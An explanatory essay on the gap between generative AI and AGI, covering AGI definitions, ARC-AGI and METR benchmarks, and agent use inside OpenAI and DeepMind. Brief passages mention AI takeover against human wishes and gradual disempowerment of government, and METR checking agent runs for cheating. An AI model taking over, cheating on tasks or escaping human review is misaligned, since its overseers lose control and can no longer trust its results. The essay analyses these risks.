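# How far generative AI is from artificial general intelligence, and whether AI could displace human government

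## What does the claim say, and what do its terms mean?

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from very large datasets and uses them to produce new text, code, images or actions. The best-known examples are large language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds capable humans across most or all cognitive tasks. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several other companies say they aim to build it. People disagree about how close they are, and about what would happen to human institutions if they succeeded.

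A common view holds that today's generative AI falls well short of AGI, and that even if AGI existed, it would be a long way from displacing human government. The first claim is about machines and the second is about institutions.

Either proposition can be true without the other. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2026 that AGI had already arrived. Less than two minutes later, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero percent. Someone who thinks AI cannot build one large company presumably does not expect it to run a state, so Huang in effect rejects the proposition that AI is far from AGI but accepts that it could not displace human government. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, leans the opposite way. She does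 not count today's systems as AGI, yet in Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026) she warns that people may overestimate them and let them make decisions they are not capable of making. A government could lose control that way to software far short of AGI.

Some simple probability makes the structure plainer. Let A be the event that AGI exists by some date, and D the event that AI has displaced human government by the same date. Then:

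P(D) = P(A) × P(D given A) + P(no A) × P(D given no A)

People who call displacement "more remote still" usually have only the first product in mind, which covers displacement with AGI. Mitchell's worry belongs to the second, which covers displacement without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of AGI is 50%, and the chance of displacement is 10% with AGI and 4% without it. The total chance of displacement is then 7%, and more than a quarter of it comes from worlds with no AGI. If the chance of AGI rises to 90%, the total rises only to 9.4%, because evidence about AGI changes the total only to the extent that AGI makes displacement more likely.

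### How a large language model is made

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every token that could come next. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run the function over an enormous body of text. At each position, an algorithm compares the probabilities with the token that actually follows. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. It is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. The algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody enters grammar or facts by hand, but weights that predict the next line of a chemistry textbook well must capture some chemistry.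 This is how a model trained to continue text becomes able to answer questions.

Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, comes next. Developers set problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a calculation with a known result or a program that must pass a set of tests. The model produces many attempts, the computer checks them, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the token sequences in successful attempts more probable. According to R&D World, OpenAI president Greg Brockman told an interviewer that better pretraining speeds up this stage because a more capable starting model makes fewer mistakes.

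The method needs a reliable checker, and much human work has none. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, built an AI judge to grade freelance projects done by other AI systems. According to its paper *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the judge passed 17.9% of the work by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. Good policy and fair rulings are surely harder to check automatically than freelance work such as ring designs and floor plans.

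After training, developers can still get better results from the same weights by using more computation on each answer. The model writes out long intermediate working before answering. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, which tests AI on unfamiliar puzzles and games, reports results for Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026, at six levels of reasoning effort. In the simplest set-up, Astra scored 17.5% at "low" and 62.7% at "max". More effort did not always raise the score (Astra scored 35.2% at "none"), but the weights were the same throughout.

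A model on its own only outputs tokens. To make an agent, developers wrap it in a program that reads some of its output as commands, carries them out and feeds back the result. In the freelance tests, the model receives a screenshot, clicks or types, receives the next screenshot, and continues for up to 24 hours on a desktop with more than 30 professional applications. A separate critic agent inspects each deliverable, and the worker agent revises it until the critic approves it or the money runs out.

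A model's weights generally stay fixed during use, so agents rely on written notes for memory. ChatGPT, for example, does not change its core weights in response to what a user types. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman calls it a detail whether memory is in the weights or on a scratchpad, as long as the system adapts to its user. The difference may matter for some definitions of AGI.

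### What counts as AGI

No definition of AGI commands general agreement, and those in use fall into three families that measure different things.

One group of definitions is based on work or its economic value. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI,'*, identifies this as the first definition to tie AGI to economic value and not to cognition alone. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers the term "transformative AI" for his variant. An AI passes his test for a given job if an employer hires it without realising it is an AI, and the threshold is passing for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. Kahn also relays reporting by The Information that a 2023 contract between Microsoft and OpenAI set the bar at $100 billion in profits. Fletcher and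 Khan (2026) observe in *Pathways to AGI* that such a clause gives both firms a reason to postpone or blur any declaration of AGI without any change in the technology. The freelance test is a more direct measure, and the best model on it, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the professional on 15.8% of projects.

Another group of definitions compares AI with human minds. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, requires an AI to at least match the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities, including reasoning, memory and perception, from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, adapts human tests for each, and gives each a weight of 10%. In 2025 GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Because the score is an average, an AI with no long-term memory could in principle reach 90%. A March 2026 framework from Google DeepMind researchers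 prevents this by requiring an AI to reach at least the human median in each of ten faculties.

ARC Prize's definition belongs to the third family, which looks at learning. It counts a system as AGI only if the system can learn every skill that people can, as efficiently as they do. François Chollet, the researcher behind its tests, argued in 2019 that developers can get a system to perform well on any particular task with enough data, so skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence. His latest test, ARC-AGI-3, therefore gives the player small turn-based games without instructions and counts the moves needed to work out the rules and win.

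GPT-6 Astra's results differ widely across these measures. When ARC Prize let it use OpenAI's own software for preserving its reasoning from one move to the next, Astra scored up to 99.9%. At the highest effort setting, it needed fewer moves than the median successful human on 96% of levels, so it beats people by that test's measure of learning efficiency. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave Astra ordinary work from their own research organisation, Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Astra tied for first place among the models but met only about two-thirds of the criteria. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, also fell short of the standard Epoch sets for employees.

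Neither result settles the matter. Epoch is one small employer with unusual work. ARC Prize declines to call Astra AGI because the games in its test have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the real world. That reservation is fair, but it means a perfect score on the best-known test of the learning definition does not satisfy the people who wrote the definition.

### Huang, Brockman and Marcus

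Much of the public disagreement in 2026 comes from people using different definitions of AGI without saying so. In his March statement, Huang was responding to a definition that Fridman had just offered him: an AI that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Huang accepted at once, then pointed out that Fridman had not said the company must last. He had in mind a simple app that a few billion people buy for 50 cents before the company goes out of business. This definition is economic, but very narrow.

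On 6 September, days after Astra's release, Huang posted that AGI had arrived, this time without defining it. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's reply that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial motive, a reasonable question because Huang's company sold the chips that trained Astra. The financial analyst Gil Luria said of the billion-dollar test that until one person with a model, or an agent alone, builds such a business, "it's a hypothetical" (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*).

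Brockman, who like Huang has a product to sell, was more cautious in the spring. He described himself as "70 to 80% there" and expected AGI within a couple of years. It would be "jagged", meaning superhuman at some tasks and poor at others, but with a minimum level of ability high enough for almost any intellectual task a person does on a computer. It is unclear what his percentage measures, so it cannot be compared with the 57% that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5. In September he told Stratechery that "we're into the AGI era now" and that most people's threshold would be met by the previous model, by Astra or by the next one. He added that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise, but it had not happened that way.

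Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, denies that AGI has arrived. He and two co-authors argue that good answers can come from a process quite unlike human judgment (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*). Their strongest example is an experiment on rating the reliability of news outlets. Language models often reached the same verdicts as human raters, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, the humans tended to hold back while the models still gave confident ratings. The essay also plays down AI's mathematical proofs as rapid recombination of existing techniques applied to isolated problems. That argument looks weaker now that Astra has helped to solve long-open problems in mathematics, as OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra*.

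Marcus's own standard has varied too. He co-authored the "well-educated adult" definition, but he also uses a list of ten tasks, drawn up for a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, including writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Very few well-educated adults could do that. Forrester seems right to complain that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually everything), and Marcus and Brundage themselves describe the criteria as covering both AGI and intelligence "on par with leading humans".

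Whether generative AI is well short of AGI depends on how AGI is defined. The claim is doubtful under Fridman's billion-dollar version, but in late 2026 it still looks true under OpenAI's charter or any rule that an AI must have no weak faculty.

### What it would mean to displace a government

"Displacing government" is just as loose. People use the phrase for situations that differ mainly in how easily humans could undo them.

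In delegation, officials hand a task or decision to an AI system and keep the power to take it back. Brockman's story about OpenAI's own chip shows what keeping that power involves. About a month before a deadline, the engineers let a model keep optimising the design without reading its changes as it went. They could do this because they had written the design so that software could verify it, and they read the changes afterwards. A ministry that lets AI draft benefit decisions, checks a sample and can return to the old procedure next week is in a similar position.

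Suppose the same ministry carries on for ten years. The staff who knew the old procedure have left, and the records exist only in a form the system reads. The minister still has the legal right to switch the system off, but millions of payments would stop if she did. This is dependence that is hard to reverse, and it has come about without anyone seizing control or changing the law.

Loss of authority goes further, in that humans can no longer make, enforce or reverse collective decisions, no matter who formally holds office. It could happen through a takeover, in which AI systems act against human wishes, or through gradual disempowerment, in which dependence on AI builds up across many institutions until nobody can undo it. David Krueger, who heads the organisation Evitable, told Scienceline that humans might no longer be in control once AGI exists.

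Only loss of authority is displacement in the full sense. Delegation is an ordinary way of governing. Dependence falls between the two, and whether it counts as displacement is disputed. Neither delegation nor dependence requires AGI, because officials need only a system that is good enough, or that they believe is good enough. That is why Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who think AGI has not arrived, still warn that overrating these systems can put authority in the wrong place. Brockman says that human oversight and control must last forever. That describes what OpenAI wants, but it doesn't show whether ministries short of time and money will go back and read the changes.

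### Unlikely, or far off

"Remote" also has two meanings: far off in time, and unlikely. The death of the Sun is certain but billions of years away, while a win in tonight's lottery is unlikely but could happen within hours. Someone who thinks AGI requires a scientific idea nobody has had yet may call it far off without thinking it unlikely. Someone who thinks states will always be able to shut AI down believes displacement is unlikely at any date, and an earlier forecast for AGI gives that person little reason to change their mind. The difference matters for preparation, since a 5% chance within three years calls for quite different measures from a 95% chance within a century.

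Huang's argument about jobs supports the "unlikely" reading. He told Fridman that computer vision became superhuman at reading scans around 2020, yet the number of radiologists grew, because reading scans was a task and the purpose of the job was to diagnose patients. The same may hold for governing. But hospitals want more diagnoses, and it is less obvious that demand for officials would grow as AI took over their tasks.

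Many people have thought that AGI is far off. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, thought it unlikely in this century. The roboticist Alan Winfield wrote in 2014 that the gap between existing AI and AGI was as wide as the gap between current space flight and travel faster than light. In 2023 the economist Basil Halperin and his co-authors argued that investors in financial markets did not expect transformative AI for decades. Halperin reasons that faster growth should raise real interest rates by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth, and he still sees no sign in bond yields of the 5% or 10% growth that some AI executives talk about.

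Many people revised their views during 2026, and several forecasting groups brought their dates for AGI forward by years. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected that the number of moves needed to learn a game would continue to separate humans from machines, but Astra proved this wrong within months. Halperin now expects the next five years to resemble the dot-com boom, "but twice as fast and twice as hard", which is still far less upheaval than believers in AGI predict. Marcus has not changed his view, and he has a bet with Brundage. If AI systems can do eight of Marcus's ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If they cannot, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

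## How far from AGI do tests place today's systems?

Marcus and Brundage's bet will be settled with a yes or a no at the end of 2027. Measuring the gap between current models and AGI before then requires testing those models. Three measures have dominated the argument in 2026: the ability score from Hendrycks and colleagues, ARC Prize's puzzles, and the time horizon, which is how METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures how long a task an AI agent can complete.

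### Ten abilities and one score

For more than a century, psychologists have given people sets of mental tests and looked at which scores rise and fall together. If people who do well on one memory test also do well on others, the tests probably draw on a common ability. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory uses this kind of evidence to group mental abilities into a few broad categories, each containing many narrow abilities. Nearly all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow the theory to some degree.

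Hendrycks and colleagues split each of their ten broad abilities into narrower ones and described tasks for these. They then scored two OpenAI models out of ten on each broad ability.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Describe the end of the Cold War | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
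| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a conversation from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
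| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored seven points for reasoning, for example, with 2 of 2 for deduction, 2 of 4 for induction (finding the rule behind some examples), 2 of 2 for working out what other people believe, 1 of 1 for planning, and 0 of 1 for adapting to an unstated rule from feedback alone. Its scores for the ten abilities add up to 57 (9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3).

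GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Of those points, 13 came from mathematics and reasoning and 10 from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored nothing. GPT-5 still lacked 43 points, 22 of them in memory. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories and for avoiding invented facts. On speed, both earned points for reading, writing and arithmetic but none for the seven tasks that test abilities such as reaction time and moving a pointer.

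The test is based on a theory about people, whose abilities tend to go together. Someone who knows a lot of history, for example, can usually also remember what they had for lunch yesterday. A model with full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories breaks that pattern, so its total is less informative than a person's would be. The total also depends on how the abilities are weighted. Counting the three memory abilities twice would lower GPT-5's total to 50%, while counting knowledge, literacy and mathematics twice would raise it to 66%. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weightings are reasonable and recommend reporting the score for each ability along with the total.

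GPT-5's zero for memory storage depends on what counts as memory. Developers compensate for the missing storage by putting earlier material back into a very long prompt or by letting the model search stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they are expensive and fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. But anyone who agrees with Brockman that a scratchpad is as good as changed weights would probably give an agent with good notes some of the ten points for memory storage.

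Both scores date from October 2025, when the same paper judged a score of 100% unlikely within a year. OpenAI has since released several stronger models. A 2026 model would most obviously do better on reasoning, because the paper counts the ARC-AGI puzzles as part of that ability and models have improved greatly on them.

### Puzzles that test learning

Each task in the first two versions of ARC-AGI usually gives the solver three to five pairs of small coloured grids, with each pair showing a pattern before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right within two attempts. In one task, described in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), red lines act as mirrors, and the solver must draw the reflections of light-blue diamonds after seeing only two examples.

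The puzzles need no language or specialist knowledge. They rely on ideas that people acquire very early, such as counting, symmetry and the fact that objects persist. ARC Prize keeps some puzzles secret so that developers cannot prepare models for them. Chollet designed ARC-AGI to measure what psychologists call fluid intelligence, the ability to handle something new. Most AI tests mainly measure crystallised intelligence, the use of knowledge already acquired.

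AI scored below 20% on the first version of ARC-AGI from its release in 2019 until 2024. Progress then came from using more computation on each puzzle. Systems proposed a rule, checked it against the examples and revised it, and some also adjusted their own weights for each puzzle. OpenAI's o3 model made the breakthrough at about $4,500 a task. A year later GPT-5.2 Pro solved 90.5% of tasks for under $12 each, although Vahdati and colleagues attribute most of the saving to running fewer attempts in parallel.

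ARC Prize responded with harder puzzles in 2025 and interactive games in 2026. Results from two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), show that scores fell with each new version of the test and then recovered quickly.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | November 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Human result | 77% (average individual) | 60% (average individual) | 100% is set by the second-best of ten first-time players |
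| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | 68.8% | 0.25% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |

The second version keeps the grids but requires several steps, each depending on the result of the last. Panels of people together solve all of it, and the average person working alone gets 60%. Vahdati and colleagues surveyed 82 approaches early in 2026 and found that every type of system did two to three times worse on version 2 than on version 1. They concluded that AI had a fundamental weakness in combining rules, but later results weaken that conclusion. In the annual competition, where teams work with limited computing power, the best entry in 2025 scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in this year's competition, and that the winner reached 91.25% with a system that runs offline.

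The third version is harder to interpret, because ARC Prize changed the scoring along with the task. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the benchmark has 135 small games, and people with no instructions solved all of them. The score for each level is

(human moves ÷ AI moves)²

with a maximum of 1, and later levels count for more. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. An AI that needs twice as many moves therefore scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. An ordinary person who takes one and a half times as many moves as that strong player would score 44%, so a score below 100% does not mean below the average human.

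Even so, the first scores were very low. ARC Prize planned to stop an AI at five times the human number of moves, and an AI that finished every level at that limit would score 4%. The best model in March, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%, so it can have finished at most about a tenth of the levels, allowing for their weights. By the summer GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto called this scandalously bad compared with a person and scandalously good compared with GPT-5.5, which was released three months earlier and scored about a twentieth as much. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software. If it did equally well on every level, it used about 26% more moves than the second-best of ten people.

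The run cost about $26,000, according to ARC Prize, or at least $190 a game, since the full benchmark has 135 games. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots cost beside score because the organisation considers efficiency part of intelligence. By that standard, Astra's result is less impressive than it looks from the percentage alone. However, the cost of solving the older puzzles fell very fast, and the cost of these games will probably fall too.

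The software around a model can matter as much as the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol kept its reasoning from one move to the next and older material was summarised when space ran out. In the official test, the software discarded the reasoning after every move. OpenAI reports that the two settings roughly tripled the model's score, to 38.3%. The starting score must therefore have been higher than the official 7.8%, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports Chollet's reply that general settings available to every customer are fair but software written for the benchmark is not. An experiment with Duke University supports his second point: with a hand-made program, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the program's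 writers knew and 0% on one they did not. Faisal notes that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% this autumn only with an adapter from its provider.

The games may also no longer be new to the models. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, so its developers could have trained it on similar games without seeing the secret ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares the model's score on these games with its score on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5 tied with the Chinese model Kimi K3 and Anthropic's own Fable 5, and it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. One private test cannot establish how Anthropic trained the model, but the result suggests that part of the jump to 30.2% came from familiarity with this kind of game, which Chollet was trying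 to exclude.

### How long a task can an AI finish?

Neither the ability score nor the puzzles give a trend covering many years of models. A test easy enough for GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, is far too easy for a model from 2026. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR solved this problem by placing easy and hard tasks on one scale, based on how long each takes a skilled person.

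The method is on a page METR keeps up to date, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can mark them. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt them as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs where it cheated. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that predicts the chance of success from the human time. One way to write it is

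p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon and k controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose the fit gives h = 4 hours and k = 1. The predicted chance of success is 80% on a one-hour task, 50% on a four-hour task and 25% on a twelve-hour task. The model's 50% time horizon is then four hours and its 80% time horizon is one hour.

These hours measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, and the AI usually works several times faster. The 50% in a 50% horizon is an average success rate across tasks. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

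Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about three hours. Taken at face value, those two points imply a k of about 0.83, and the curve predicts 99% success only on tasks that take a person about four minutes. That is a long extrapolation, and METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them. Still, it shows that a sentence like "this AI can do two days' work" leaves out how reliably the AI succeeds.

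Marcus made a similar complaint in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* when the Mythos figure appeared. He called 50% a low bar, pointed out that the graph covers only software, and said that reliability was the real problem with generative AI. METR agrees that the figure covers a narrow range of work. But it expects horizons at higher success rates to grow similarly, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. If that is right, demanding more reliability delays when AI reaches a given task length but does not prevent it.

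METR's original 2025 study found that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated. The doubling time over the whole period was still about the same, at 196 days, but it was 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At those rates, horizons grow about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold a year. An essay on the update, *METR Time Horizons*, estimates growth at roughly tenfold a year and predicts that it will slow once developers are already spending a large share of their computing power on reinforcement learning.

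The shorter doubling times rest on rather thin data. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists GPT-5 at three hours in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 at twelve in February 2026, which is two doublings in six months. But METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, which would mean anywhere from less than one doubling to more than four. David Rein of METR said that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it".

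The noise comes from having too few tasks that the best models fail. To locate the task length at which success drops to 50%, METR needs many failures on longer tasks, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks, because METR had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. In March, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she did not take the 12-hour figure literally. METR now warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. The 80% horizon of about three hours is probably the better figure to quote for Mythos, because METR has more tasks of that length.

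ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. METR's choice of tasks affects the trend more. Changing the set cut the post-2023 doubling time from 165 days to 131 and raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. METR (2026) also found a mistake in its curve-fitting in March, and correcting it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

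Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions the scale of METR's graph. He estimated from the data how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI, and found that tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for a model. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although the graph shows both as the same tenfold step. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes and OpenAI's o1, at the end of 2024, about 40 minutes, so some of the fast growth between them may reflect this easy stretch. The growth since then has been on harder tasks, which makes it more impressive than it looks on the graph.

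METR published its newest results on 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated publicly available models on abilities relevant to AI research and concluded that those abilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new set includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and that growth is still exponential on some abilities. Models did much worse on work that needed judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

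### Checkable answers and tests that run out

Critics of these tests mostly object to their reliance on automatic marking, which lets METR and ARC Prize test many models on many tasks. Reinforcement learning depends on the same kind of marking, so developers can often train models to do well on the tasks that are easy to test. Progress on those tasks will then be faster than progress on other work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, cites METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones: none involves dealing with other people or agents, few require careful use of limited resources, and few penalize mistakes. He also argues that METR measured its human completion times on a small and unrepresentative group.

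Some of the critics' best evidence comes from METR, whose *Notes* report that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed an automatic test. There is a similar gap inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October, agents there completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, whereas the curve for Mythos gives about 80% for a three-hour task. This comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ.

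METR says that an eight-hour horizon is closer to what a new employee or outside contractor could do in eight hours without knowing the project, and that real jobs are messier than its tasks. It has never claimed that its horizons apply to whole jobs. But it has also found similar exponential growth in other kinds of work, from different starting points. If the horizon on messy work is ten times shorter than on METR's tasks, and both double every 131 days, messy work is only about 14 months behind. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam says he thinks the horizon on messy work is growing more slowly, so the gap widens every month. He may be right, but his growth figures cover only June to October at one company, which is very little evidence for a trend.

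Saturation is the other common complaint, and AI tests had this problem long before METR's graph. By 2018, according to Second Thoughts, language models were beating people on a test of reading comprehension while remaining useless for most tasks. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to 100% (with the provider's adapter) in about nine months. A saturated test can show that a model has passed a certain level, but not by how much. It also doesn't show whether the test was a good measure of general ability or merely hard at the time.

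Test-makers have tried different remedies. Hendrycks and colleagues define abilities by describing tasks rather than fixing a set of questions, so graders can switch to better tests as old ones become less useful. But two graders may disagree. ARC Prize replaces its puzzles with a new kind each time. METR has added open-ended work that its staff judge, which the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor called a welcome change. This work is slow to mark, however, and the failure of the AI-designed tests is hard to interpret without knowing how often METR's staff find a human colleague's design useful.

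METR has also tried a measure with no maximum score. In July it compared how much people and AI agents must spend to get the same improvement, and called the budget at which both achieve the same gain the "expenditure horizon". The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, which used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 to spend, had estimated horizons from $0 to $3,300, and the best, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster. A contest like this cannot saturate in the usual way, because training can nearly always be made faster, but a computer still scores the entries.

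## What do AI systems still fail at in real work?

METR's speed contest had a fixed goal and automatic scoring, which office work often lacks. Lee points out that in a real workplace, tasks depend on other tasks, goals shift, and colleagues may disagree about whether somebody did a job well. Since September 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published figures on how AI agents handle work of this kind, which the companies' own researchers give them every day.

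### Agents at work in OpenAI and Google

In September OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research staff were running 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, calculates that this is 24.8 hours of agent running time per eight-hour human day, and warns that it does not mean 3.1 times as much research, because an agent that spends six hours on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that spends six hours solving the problem. By October the figure had risen to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, eleven times the level in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de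 inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Output grew in every phase between January and August, notably in technical help and the monitoring of training runs. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. High-level planning remained a minimal share of what the agents wrote. That measure probably understates planning, since a decision to drop a project can take one sentence, while the project's code can take thousands of lines. But OpenAI says that people still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

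OpenAI had an AI system review the records, judge whether the agent did what the researcher asked, and estimate how long a person would have needed. In the six months to July, more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. According to OpenAI's November update, agents finished 35% of tasks of that length on their own in October, up from 13% in March.

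OpenAI's reported rates could overstate how often agents succeed. The Center for AI Safety's AI judge passed nearly three times as much freelance work as human evaluators did, and OpenAI's classifier may err in the same direction.

Success varies more with the kind of task than with its length. Agents succeeded on 79% of requests to monitor a training run, but on only 35% of requests to launch one and 25% of requests to write code for the systems that serve models to users. The Russian technology site iXBT also reports, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which OpenAI trains and tests models. The agents do well when they watch or explain something that already exists, but much worse when they have to build something that other people's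 work will depend on.

OpenAI's staff describe a weakness in judgement as well. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents still struggle to plan experiments and produce reliable results, and work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person a long time to correct. Infobae reports that researchers credited people with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. The answers changed slightly for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. One researcher on pretraining credited OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with key insights, and another said that his own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. A colleague had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

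Despite these failures, 27 of 28 researchers in a small poll preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career human engineer and a 2024 model. An agent that fails half the time can still be useful if a researcher can run several at once and quickly discard the failures. It is much less useful where mistakes are hard to spot.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) similarly finds that AI is automating some of DeepMind's own research but that humans remain involved. iXBT summarises the figures in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). AI writes more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but people fully delegated only 11.9% of code changes to an agent in September, up from 7.5% in April. The other 88% or so still needed a person's edits. The share of changes fully delegated is a better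 guide than the share of code written by AI to how much Google's engineers trust the agent. Argon, Google's flagship model, solved about half of an internal DeepMind test.

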